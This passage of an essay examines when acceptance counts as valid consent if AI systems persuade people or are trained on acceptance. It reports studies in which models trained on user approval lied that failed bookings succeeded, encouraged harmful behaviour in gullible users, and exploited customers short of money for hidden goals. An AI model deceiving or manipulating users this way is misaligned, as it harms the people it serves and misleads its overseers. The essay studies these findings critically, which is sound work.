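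There is less evidence about order. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book that they expected to receive. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When a search engine moved sponsored books into the top results, participants chose one 22.4% of the time, not reliably more than the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, participants chose one 26.8% of the time, which is above chance but not reliably different from the search engine result. Position alone seems to have had a small effect at most. However, the experiment varied the order of options, not of facts, so it does not show whether a kidney donor's answer depends on hearing about the complications before meeting the recipient.

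A proposer may also surround an unwelcome fact with so many others that people give it little weight. The UK Supreme Court raised a similar concern when it warned doctors against bombarding patients with technical information. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) provide some relevant evidence in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They had AI models and champion debaters try to change people's minds about British policies in text chats. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

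The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and were more persuasive than the debaters. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims, and its advantage disappeared even over debaters who had practised against the AI. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate. Someone who cannot pick out the false claims among 37 might also overlook the one true claim that matters most to her, but the researchers did not test this.

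### Making refusal costly

A lender can state every fact plainly on screen and still make "no" harder to choose than "yes". Designers use the term "dark patterns" for interface techniques that push people into decisions against their own interests. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) studies three of them: preselecting "Agree", using colour to make the "Agree" button stand out, and making refusal take more work (obstruction). Whether all three count as manipulation depends on the definition of manipulation, which is disputed.

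Such designs are common even where the law requires consent to be freely given. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites an analysis of the top 500 German websites, which found that 86% of those with a "reject" option on their cookie banners used visual design to nudge people towards accepting. In *The Behavioural Implementation of Privacy Regulation*, Sylwestrzak (2026) examined consent screens using data on 8,000 domains, with samples from Poland, France and the Netherlands and a global benchmark. The samples differed systematically in how sites structured refusal, although the GDPR applies in all three countries. Sylwestrzak concludes that how difficult it is to refuse depends on whether the option exists, how sites present it, and the intermediary systems that shape many consent screens.

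Withdrawing consent can be harder still. The GDPR requires companies to make it as easy as giving consent, but *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) reports that withdrawal was difficult on 57% of EU domains. Sites periodically updated their banners to comply with the rules but also introduced new dark patterns.

These surveys describe screens but do not measure how many people would have refused on a fairer one. Experiments can measure this in principle, but *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) repeats a warning that many of them are small. It adds that participants may click "accept" out of habit, because so many banners give them no real choice. If so, one site's design can affect what people do on another, and even a well-designed banner may collect unthinking acceptances. PYMNTS's *Contextual Consent* (2026) describes related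 evidence from a large digital platform, including a randomised field experiment. Users' decisions about one consent request affected their decisions about others, although privacy law evaluates each request separately.

A burdensome refusal process is a different problem from misleading wording. Suppose the loan applicant knows that the lender will use her pharmacy payments, and she would rather say no. Refusing takes five more screens and her lunch break is nearly over, so she accepts. Because more information would not change her answer, her yes passes the test of informed acceptance.

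Dougherty's account of duress fits the applicant's case better. If the lender added the five screens only to make refusing tiresome, she has a legitimate complaint about the penalty it attached to saying no. That penalty is tiny compared with having one's glasses smashed, and it would be odd to say that an extra click always invalidates consent. But a small inconvenience can decide a choice when little is at stake, as it is for most people with any one cookie banner. Knowing what the applicant would have done if both answers had taken one click would help show whether her yes reflects what she wants.

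### Persuasion by AI models

A consent screen gives everyone the same text, but an AI model can answer each person's doubts with further facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how far such conversations change people's minds. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed political issues, from a set of 707, with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that nobody had tried to persuade. GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word written message.

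The researchers tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective, and was 27% more persuasive than just telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

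Models tended to become less accurate as they became more persuasive. In the conditions the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

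A rule against lying might protect people less than one would hope, because a lender's chatbot could replace its false claims with true ones that favour the loan and perhaps persuade just as many people. Some of this persuasion would be legitimate, since an applicant who changes her mind after hearing twenty true and relevant facts may be better informed. But the chatbot might also leave out facts that matter to her decision, and neither accuracy scores nor ratings of agreement can reveal the omission.

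AI models can now out-persuade highly skilled people. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues and prepare in advance. The AI models still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to a model fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline is more reassuring about politics than about consent, because the effect only has to last until a person clicks to accept, and a borrower who has lost enthusiasm for a loan six months later still owes the money.

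Most of these results concern political attitudes, and a person who changes their opinion has not given anyone permission to do anything. Methods that change opinions also may not produce acceptances. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 points more likely to sign a real petition, but the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Learning correlated with changes in attitude but not with changes in behaviour.

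Hackenburg and colleagues also tested behaviour by letting people donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and others to professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and talking to a fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence. A donation is a real acceptance, but the stake was small and there were no complicated terms, so the result is weak evidence about consent to loans or surgery.

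The e-book experiment tested a choice closer to the kind a proposer seeks. When Salvi and colleagues instructed the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% of participants chose one, compared with 26.8% when it only listed them first. The promotion changed the choice of about a third of participants, and because the researchers assigned sponsorship at random, the promoted books were no better on average than the others. The models rarely made up facts. The tactics most strongly associated with success were adding caveats about the other books and describing those books briefly and flatly. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not assign the tactics at random, but a chatbot could use both without saying anything false.

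Telling people about the promotion made little difference. When participants received an advance warning and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5% still chose one, which is not reliably lower than the 61.2% who did so without the warning and labels. When the researchers instead told the chatbot to hide its aim, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, and participants were very poor at identifying which books it had promoted.

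Salvi and colleagues then ran something close to a test of informed acceptance. Participants chose between keeping their book and taking $1, and chose again after learning which books were sponsored and what the experiment was for. About a third kept the book at first. In the groups where the chatbot had promoted books, that share fell by around five percentage points after the explanation, so most of those who had kept their book still wanted it.

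The fall was just as large among participants who had seen the warning and the labels, so a fuller explanation of the sponsorship seems to have changed some answers even among people who already knew about it. Nobody told participants what the chatbot had failed to mention about the other books, which was probably the information that mattered most, or offered them one of those books instead. Someone might prefer a promoted book to a dollar and still have chosen a different book if the chatbot had described both books with equal care.

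## What happens when a system is rewarded for being accepted?

In the e-book experiment, researchers told a chatbot to promote certain books. Without giving any such instruction, a company can let its software try many replies, score each one by whether the customer accepted, and adjust the software so that high-scoring replies become more common. Researchers call this reinforcement learning and the score the reward. The software may pick up persuasive tactics that nobody at the company chose or knows about. It may also change what customers want, not only what they believe.

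Training a system to be accepted can make the evidence we use to judge consent unreliable. Suppose a lender has ten versions of its loan screen. With nine of them, people mostly accept only if the loan suits them. The tenth hides the cost so well that nearly everyone accepts. If the lender picks a version at random, it will use the tenth one time in ten, so a yes is usually decent evidence that the loan suits the applicant. But if it picks the version that gets the most acceptances, it will always use the tenth, and a yes will be almost no evidence of that. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

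The proposer need not intend any of this. Suppose Kumar's babysitter, in *Consent across power differentials*, sincerely wants the child to choose the afternoon's activity, but knows that she will say baking if he asks her in the kitchen and the park if he asks her at the front door. He has to ask her somewhere, and if he tosses a coin to pick the place, the toss will determine the activity.

Kumar lists intelligence, speed and private information among the sources of such power. A system that has talked to a million customers may have all three. Unlike the babysitter, it doesn't need to predict anyone's answer, because training has already favoured the replies that get accepted.

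### Five indicators and how to game them

A click is the simplest indicator to reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example in which a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one earns the system −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who sincerely values each later one at +100. Over *H* steps the system earns −100 + 100(*H* − 1), or 100(*H* − 2), which is positive whenever there are more than two steps. A system that maximises Bob's reactions as they occur will therefore convert him, although the original Bob would never have wanted this.

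Clicks can also reflect frustration. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, describe an experiment that found "negative engagement", in which people clicked because they had trouble finding what they were looking for. A system that maximised clicks would make the information harder to find.

A system that is rewarded when people pass a comprehension quiz can coach them on the tested facts and leave out the rest, though a quiz seems harder to game because people have to learn something to pass. The system might also give convincing but wrong explanations. The nearest evidence comes from a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that the study found training on human feedback can lead language models to mislead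 the people who evaluate their answers to factual and coding questions. An independent answer key would offer some protection, since an applicant who believed a false explanation of a tested term would fail.

The absence of complaints is weaker evidence still, because people can't complain about problems they don't know about. In one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, simulated users asked a chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. The users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training on their ratings, the chatbot told them that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller would presumably complain at the airport, but the chatbot would already have been rewarded. A loan applicant might never find out why her interest rate went up.

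Asking people later whether they are glad they agreed can fail as a test of consent, because the system may have changed what they want. Steven Byrnes remarks in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that a brainwashed person would by definition be happy to have been brainwashed. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly, feeling content and endorsing a result that would have horrified her at the start.

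Later endorsement can mislead even without such drastic changes. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preferences were initially weak. A proposer that obtains a yes may therefore gain some endorsement simply because the person said yes. People may also fail to notice that they have been steered. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI advisers had a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful.

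The last indicator, predicted acceptance, can fail even when the prediction is accurate. Gorman and Armstrong built a simple model of a system that recommends videos. The chance that someone watches a video to the end depends on how closely it matches her preferences, such as her taste in stories, and her irrationalities, such as her weakness for cliffhangers:

P(watches) = e^(−*d*² − *t*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the video and her preferences, and *t* is the distance between the video's tricks and the ones that work on her. The video's value to her depends only on her preferences and equals 10 − 100*d*², where zero is the value of doing something else.

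Suppose one video has *d*² = 0.05 and *t*² = 0.75. She will watch it with probability e^(−0.8), about 45%, and it is worth +5 to her. Another has *d*² = 0.15 and *t*² = 0.05. She will watch it with probability e^(−0.2), about 82%, but it is worth −5. A system that maximises acceptance recommends the second video.

Gorman and Armstrong simulated 150 users, with 1,000 new videos to choose from each day. A system that knew everything about the users got them to finish about 77% of its videos, and the average value to them was about −2.4. A system that always picked the video the user would most prefer got them to finish about 46%, but the average value was about +3. These figures illustrate the problem but don't estimate its size, because Gorman and Armstrong assumed that tricks matter as much as preferences.

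Wu and colleagues' model of data-sharing decisions could save users trouble if it only answered requests on their behalf. The same predictions would be more dangerous if a company used them to decide what to request and how, because greater accuracy would help the company find requests that people accept against their own interests.

### Models trained on approval

Williams and colleagues were early to show that language models trained on user approval can learn to manipulate users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used other models to simulate users who gave positive or negative feedback. They trained the model on this feedback, then repeated the process with new conversations. The model booked tickets, discussed users' personal problems, advised them on risky decisions and answered political questions.

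Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When users wanted support for drug use, violence or theft, the chatbot learned to encourage them. When they were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the negative consequences.

The researchers had designed these users to reward bad replies, which most real people might not do. They therefore ran a version of the therapy-like conversations in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The background information about this 2% implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A lender that checked 100 random conversations would expect only two to involve such users.

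Attempts to fix the problem sometimes hid it. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce its harmful behaviour in the therapy-like conversations, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking chatbot then stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Such questions are harder to forbid than lies, because a good travel agent might ask them too.

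These experiments show what training can do when some feedback rewards manipulation, but not how common such feedback is among real users. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used a reward closer to acceptance. They had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between pairs of texts, and the researchers trained the models on the ones the majority preferred. In one version, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments.

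With this version, Qwen's social media posts were preferred to those of the untrained model 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's posts were preferred 52.4% of the time, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Training for approval therefore doesn't always make a model less truthful, although most of the harmful behaviours the researchers measured increased.

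The sales results are the most relevant to consent. After training, Llama's pitches won 55.9% of comparisons with the original model's, and real people preferred them in 520 of 925 cases. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.28% to 2.60%. That rise is too small to explain most of the improvement, unless the check missed many false claims. A rule against misrepresentation would probably not have prevented most of the increase in persuasiveness.

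Commercial developers can also train a system too far towards predicted approval. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot built between January 2024 and April 2025. The developers trained a reward model to predict which replies people would prefer, then trained the chatbot to score well on it. On user conversations, the reward model rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. But in a randomised test with real users, a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

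A lender could likewise treat a sudden jump in acceptances after retraining as a reason to investigate. But the chatbot's developers discovered their mistake because they wanted engagement and could measure it. A lender that wants valid consent has no equally direct measure to compare with its acceptance rate. Engagement would not work as that measure, because Bob engages more after the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist.

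Jiang and colleagues tested more recent models, but gave each model a goal in its instructions rather than training it. They wrote 540 everyday scenarios, each with two options, and recorded which one each of 15 models recommended. They then told each model to get the customer to take the other option. In one example, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. With the goal of promoting the voucher, it cited her lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

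Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal. To test whether the models exploited vulnerable customers more than others, the researchers compared messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". Among the nine open models, an explicit goal raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those who were not. For anxious customers, the difference was 6.7 points. The models didn't target customers who said they had nobody to talk to. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of its replies under any instruction, so developers can apparently build models that resist such goals.

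The researchers also trained detectors to find exploitative replies. Given only the reply, the detectors were right 79% of the time. Language models without special training averaged at most 62%, and guessing would score 50%. The detectors did worse on vulnerabilities missing from their training data. A regulator could use the detectors to choose conversations for closer inspection, but they are wrong too often to be used to decide whether a particular customer's consent was valid.

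*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses such tactics separately from how well they work, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. Jiang and colleagues report that Akbulut and colleagues, in a study of 10,101 people, found that a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict its success. A lender could therefore cut the number of manipulative replies its model gives without much reducing the number of people it manipulates.

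### Can we define manipulation and forbid it?

With a precise definition of manipulation, developers could penalise it during training. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four features a definition might use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of how the system's actions affect the user and how the user affects the reward. A chatbot rewarded when applicants accept loans has an incentive to influence them. But it may never discover a manipulative tactic, and a chatbot without this incentive may still copy manipulative language from its training data.

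Intent distinguishes a deliberate pattern from an accident. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects an objective. There is no agreed way to measure this. Asking a system to write out its reasoning may not help, because Williams and colleagues found that their models almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. But a definition that ignores intent would also cover a harmful reply that a system produced once, at random, while exploring.

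Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. They say that someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not. Yet in the e-book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels barely reduced the chatbot's influence. In *SHAPE*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023) distinguish hiding an intention to influence from hiding the means. The labels revealed that the chatbot was promoting certain books, but not that it was describing the others briefly and flatly.

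To measure harm, we have to judge how the person would otherwise have fared and which changes are bad for them. Even if we could agree on those judgements, harm seems the wrong test for consent. If a chatbot tricks the loan applicant into a loan that turns out well, she still has not given valid consent, just as the father whose daughter hides the salt has not agreed to a healthier diet.

Defining valid consent as acceptance without manipulation may also be circular, because we may need to know what people have consented to before we can identify manipulation. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues list the absence of informed consent among the reasons influence may be unethical, and Carroll and colleagues use "meaningfully assent" to distinguish manipulation from persuasion.

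Incentive seems the most useful of the four features to a regulator, because a company can hardly deny knowing what it rewards. It is also the furthest from what people ordinarily mean by manipulation. A regulator could forbid lenders to reward chatbots for acceptance during training, but would also have to watch how lenders choose between chatbots. Carroll and colleagues point out that repeatedly retraining and adjusting a system may favour manipulative strategies that increase profits, even without reinforcement learning. A lender that tries twenty chatbots and keeps the one that sells the most loans is selecting for acceptance, even if it did not reward acceptance in training.

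### What would the person have wanted otherwise?

Byrnes considers whether we can distinguish counsel from manipulation by comparing an AI's influence with some baseline. He wants a definition precise enough to build into the motivations of a future AI that works somewhat like a human brain. Some of his objections concern that project and matter less for judging consent.

One possible baseline is what the person would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. In 2024, Max Harms proposed a version of this that penalizes an AI for changing people's values at all. Harms admitted that this would discourage even a harmless conversation about the history of philosophy, but knew of no better formal definition. Byrnes objected that plain facts can also change what people want.

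Harms replied that the penalty should apply only to changes in what people want for its own sake, not to changes in their plans. He gave the example of taking a detour on his drive home after learning that an accident had closed the road, when he still wanted to get home. On this view, an AI may tell someone that a shop is closed, but may not tell her harrowing stories about pigs to make her care more about them. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection, but he still doesn't know how to build such an abstract distinction into the AI he has in mind.

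Using the distinction to judge consent doesn't require building it into anything, and it works well for the loan. Telling the applicant about the pharmacy payments might change her plan to borrow, but not what she values. The distinction works less well for the kidney donor, who came to care about the recipient after meeting him. An AI that arranged their meeting would have changed her values, though this doesn't seem wrong if she wanted to meet him. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that honesty is enough when an AI affects people's predictions, but that it needs explicit permission to change their preferences. Someone might gladly let an AI make her enjoy salads more than burgers, but she would want it to ask first. However, the AI could also influence whether she gives that permission.

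It is also unclear what it means for the AI to do nothing. For a social media feed, Carroll and colleagues ask whether the alternative is random posts, posts in date order, a competitor's feed or no feed. Kanwal and Tran raise a deeper problem, which is that people often form their preferences while answering a question. If the applicant has never thought about who might see her pharmacy payments, she may have no existing preference for the lender to leave alone.

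Holding the AI to what the person wanted at the start doesn't help either. In their paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot rewarded in training for satisfying the initial preferences of a user named Charlie. If Charlie initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have come to question them without it.

Byrnes also considers a baseline of ideal reflection. On this view, an AI gives counsel if it moves someone towards what she would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking, and manipulates her if it moves her away. He shares some of the doubts of critics of full-information theories, but his main objection is that he doesn't know how to train an AI to have such an abstract motivation.

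A commenter describes an alternative that he attributes, with low confidence, to the research group ARC Theory. The AI would judge each action it might take by what the person's possible future selves would think of it, including the selves who would result from its other possible actions. If an extraordinarily persuasive advertisement would make someone want a world full of paperclips, the self who saw it would approve. But most of her possible future selves would not have seen it and would be appalled, so the AI should not show it to her. This deals with brainwashing better than asking the person afterwards, because the self an action produces is not the only one judging it. Someone still has to decide which future selves count and how much. The commenter admits that the proposal would probably give terrible results with extremely intelligent AI if it relied only on future humans.

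The baseline that best fits Byrnes's intuitions is an AI indifferent to the person's conclusion. It would supply relevant information without trying to produce any particular belief or desire. Byrnes rejects this baseline because he wants advanced AI to explain difficult new ideas, such as how to make AI safe. He compares the AI he wants to a disagreeable nerd who notices when people are confused and keeps looking for a better explanation. Such an AI has to care whether people understand, and what they understand affects what they want.

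One reply is that an AI could aim for people to understand the arguments fully without aiming for them to agree, which seems right for consent. A good surgeon tries hard to make a patient understand the risk of paralysis but lets him decide whether to have the operation. A lender could reward its chatbot for the applicant's understanding rather than her acceptance. The chatbot could still game the comprehension quiz, but doing so would not directly increase sales. It could also influence her decision by choosing which arguments to explain.

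Another commenter suggests checking whether the outcome depends on who is listening. If an AI is steering everyone toward pink ponies, it will adapt its arguments to each person, but they will all end up choosing pink ponies. If it is giving advice, people with different values will reach different conclusions. The commenter admits that good advice sometimes leads everyone to the same answer, as when a building is on fire. But the test works well for the e-book experiment, where the promoting chatbot led most readers to books that the researchers had picked at random.

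Carroll and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences an AI should serve when those preferences change over time. Each either allowed influence that seems wrong or was so restrictive that, in many settings, the AI could do nothing. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences to serve. Even a baseline that fails in some cases can help identify clear abuses, such as telling a customer short of money to take $150 instead of $420.

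### Keeping the decision open

Kumar doubts that we should think of consent as a single event, in which one party gathers information, the two agree on terms, and the first party then acts. He thinks much of respecting someone is giving them recourse, room to change their mind, and a chance to realise things they couldn't have anticipated. The child who chose baking because she was in the kitchen can say after ten minutes that she would rather go to the park. The babysitter did influence her first answer, but this matters less if the child can easily change it.

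For the loan applicant, recourse might mean a month in which she can return the money without a fee, or a right to have the lender delete what it inferred from her pharmacy payments. The month would give her time to learn things the lender's screen left out, from sources the lender doesn't control. It would also weaken the lender's incentive to rush applicants into accepting, because the lender would lose many of those customers within the month.

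Recourse works badly when a decision is hard to reverse. A kidney donor cannot take her kidney back, and a borrower who has spent the money cannot easily return it. Recourse also fails if the system has changed what the person wants. Alice could tell her assistant at any time to go back to refusing fast food, but she no longer wants it to. If the lender rewards its software for keeping customers, withdrawals become another indicator that the software might learn to game, by making cancelling tiresome or sending a reassuring message on the twenty-ninth day.

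Kumar therefore suggests that the only true solution may be to reduce the difference in power itself and make decisions jointly. Limiting the data a lender may hold would help, because its power over applicants comes partly from what it knows about them, but Gorman and Armstrong's model suggests that this would not be enough. A recommender that started with no knowledge of its users did worse at first than one that knew everything about them, but it moved towards that system's performance by tracking which videos users finished. A limit would also have to cover what the system can learn from customers' responses.

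Applicants could also gain power through their own advisers or organisations that negotiate with lenders for them. An adviser with comparable skill might notice a tactic that an applicant would miss. But the applicant would then depend on the adviser, which could influence her in the same ways, particularly if a lender paid it commission.

Kumar doesn't believe that anyone can completely remove differences in power. A babysitter will always know more than a small child, and some adults have cognitive disabilities that leave them dependent on others' judgement. He also asks how people who start out unequal could work out together a fair way to decide, since the stronger party can influence that discussion too. He considers that people's wishes may be too indefinite to be what we should respect. His best guess at an alternative is continuing dialogue within an inclusive community, which he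 admits is not a complete answer.

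## How can the effect of each fact on the answer be written down?

A discussion about consent is easier if both sides can look up what the person knew when she agreed. The usual record, "the user consented", gives her answer but not the facts she had or the answers she would have given with different facts.

We can replace this record with a function, which is a rule that gives one output for each combination of inputs:

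A(*p*, *D*, *w*, *o*) = yes or no

This acceptance function returns the answer a particular person would give, at a particular time, to a proposal *p* after someone tells her the facts *D* in wording *w* and order *o*. The notation is not standard and does not come from an existing model of consent. The facts in *D* are drawn from a list *L* of true facts about the proposal. If *D* is empty, she sees only the offer, and if *D* = *L*, she also sees everything on the list.

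When someone says yes, we learn one value of this function. The loan applicant's ticked box records her answer to the screen she saw, and any other value is a claim about what she would have done. Informed acceptance is the claim that A(*p*, *L*, *w*, *o*) = yes, so anyone who makes it has to specify the list, wording and order. In the lung cancer experiment, people's choices depended on *w* although *D* stayed the same, and the kidney donor's answer depended on *o*.

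Real people are less consistent than this and may answer the same question differently on different days. A more realistic function would give the probability of a yes, which researchers would have to estimate by experiment.

### A tariff with three missing facts

An energy company advertises a new tariff that will save a customer £120. It does not mention an £80 fee for leaving her current contract, a later price rise that will cost her £70, or a £20 credit for new customers. She adds up the amounts she knows about and accepts if the total is positive. If we keep the proposal, wording and order fixed, her answer depends only on *D*, the set of omitted facts that the company chooses to disclose. With three such facts, there are eight possible disclosures.

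| Facts disclosed besides the saving | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | £120 | Yes |
| Exit fee | £40 | Yes |
| Price rise | £50 | Yes |
| Credit | £140 | Yes |
| Exit fee, price rise | −£30 | No |
| Exit fee, credit | £60 | Yes |
| Price rise, credit | £70 | Yes |
| Exit fee, price rise, credit | −£10 | No |

She refuses when the company discloses everything, but she accepts under six of the eight possible disclosures. The company could disclose two of the three facts, including one of the drawbacks, and she would still accept.

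Adding any one fact to the advertisement doesn't change the customer's answer, so someone who tested the facts one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. The exit fee and the price rise reverse her answer only when she learns about both. A decision-changing set is one or more true facts that reverse a person's answer when the person learns all of them. For someone who already knows *D*, *S* is a decision-changing set if A(*D* ∪ *S*) ≠ A(*D*), where *D* ∪ *S* contains all the facts in either set. The set is minimal if no smaller part of it reverses the answer. For a customer who has seen only the advertisement, the fee and the price rise form the only minimal set.

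If she already knows about the price rise, learning about the fee is enough to change her mind. Whether the fee is decisive therefore depends on what else she knows.

Sometimes one fact is enough to reverse the answer. *From Actions to Obligations* (2026) gives a formal example in which someone must choose between two drugs for a patient without knowing that the patient is allergic to one of them. For that person, the drug that would cause the reaction has an expected value of 50 and the other has 40. For a colleague who knows about the allergy, the values are 0 and 40. The example concerns what the person choosing ought to do, but one fact can reverse the answer about what the patient would accept in the same way.

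In the tariff example, a court that asks about each omission separately would let off a company that hid all three facts but not one that hid only the fee. If the company hides all three, the customer would still have accepted had it told her only about the fee or only about the price rise, so neither omission seems to have caused her yes. If it discloses the price rise and the credit but hides the fee, that omission clearly did cause her yes. The court can avoid this inconsistency by considering the omissions together, as the *Canterbury* judges did when they allowed a "cluster of risks" to be material. Dougherty's principle can also avoid it, if the breach that explains her yes is the company's failure to disclose both charges.

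### When another fact restores the yes

If the credit is £50 instead of £20, the total under full disclosure is £20 and the customer accepts. But if she learns about the fee and the price rise without the credit, the total is still −£30 and she refuses. She still accepts under the other six disclosures. Someone who wanted to stop the sale could therefore tell her only about the two charges, without saying anything false, and she would refuse a deal she would accept if she knew all the facts.

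*Defeaters in Epistemology*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a similar problem in the study of knowledge. You see Tom Grabit steal a library book. Unknown to you, his mother says that Tom was abroad and that his identical twin was at the library. If you learned of her statement, you would no longer be justified in believing that Tom was the thief. But she is a compulsive liar and there is no twin, and learning this would restore your justification. Her statement is a misleading defeater. On one view, a genuine defeater is one that no further evidence defeats.

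When the credit is £50, the two charges resemble the mother's statement because another true fact cancels their effect. When the credit is £20, no other fact on the list changes the answer back to yes. The comparison is imperfect because the mother's statement suggests something false, while the charges are real and the customer is right to count them.

Acceptance on the full list requires only that A(*L*) = yes. Acceptance under every partial disclosure is a stricter standard, which requires that A(*D*) = yes for every set *D* taken from *L*, including *L* itself. The tariff with the £50 credit meets the first standard but not the second.

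The stricter standard resembles what logicians call "safe belief", which is belief that a person would keep whatever true information she received. Andersen, Bolander and colleagues (2015) study its logic in *Bisimulation and expressivity for conditional belief, degrees of belief, and safe belief*. Similarly, if a customer would accept under every partial disclosure, nobody can change her answer by choosing which facts to tell her.

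This is useful to know, but valid consent should not require it. A patient may accept a life-saving operation when she knows its risks and benefits, even though she would refuse if she heard only the risks. Her informed consent is still valid. Informed acceptance is therefore better interpreted as acceptance given the full list of facts.

### Why reversible refusals amount to acceptance

Acceptance on the full list can also be stated in terms of refusals. Suppose that the list is finite, the wording and order are fixed, and the customer takes in everything the company discloses. A fixed order means that the company always presents the facts in the same sequence and skips any that it leaves out. The following two statements are then equivalent:

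1. A(*L*) = yes.
2. For every *D* with A(*D*) = no, there is a larger set *E*, containing all of *D* and taken from *L*, with A(*E*) = yes.

In other words, the customer accepts on the full list exactly when further true facts from the list could reverse any refusal.

To prove this, suppose that she accepts on the full list. If she refuses after some disclosure, that disclosure must have left something out. Disclosing the rest gives her the full list, and she accepts, so her refusal was reversible. Conversely, suppose that every refusal is reversible. If she refused on the full list, no facts would be left to reverse that refusal, so she must accept on the full list.

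The same argument with "yes" and "no" swapped proves that she refuses on the full list exactly when further facts could reverse any acceptance. Once she knows about both charges, the company can reverse her refusal with the £50 credit but not with the £20 credit, which is too small.

In a dispute about consent, the proof means that someone who finds facts that turn a customer's yes into a no has not necessarily shown that her informed answer is no. The company may be able to reply with other facts that turn it back into a yes. If the list of facts is finite, these replies must run out, and her informed answer is then the one she gives when she knows every fact on the list.

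An endless list may have no such final answer. If a deal had an unlimited number of £100 charges and £100 credits, enough further charges could always turn a yes into a no, and enough further credits could turn it back. Critics of full-information theories doubt that anyone could know everything relevant to a choice, and the proof doesn't remove that doubt because it applies only to a list that somebody has drawn up.

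It also assumes that each larger set of facts is presented afresh in the fixed order. In an ordinary conversation, new facts come last, so they may not have the effect they would have had earlier on someone like the kidney donor, whose answer depends on the order.

### A customer who takes in only two facts

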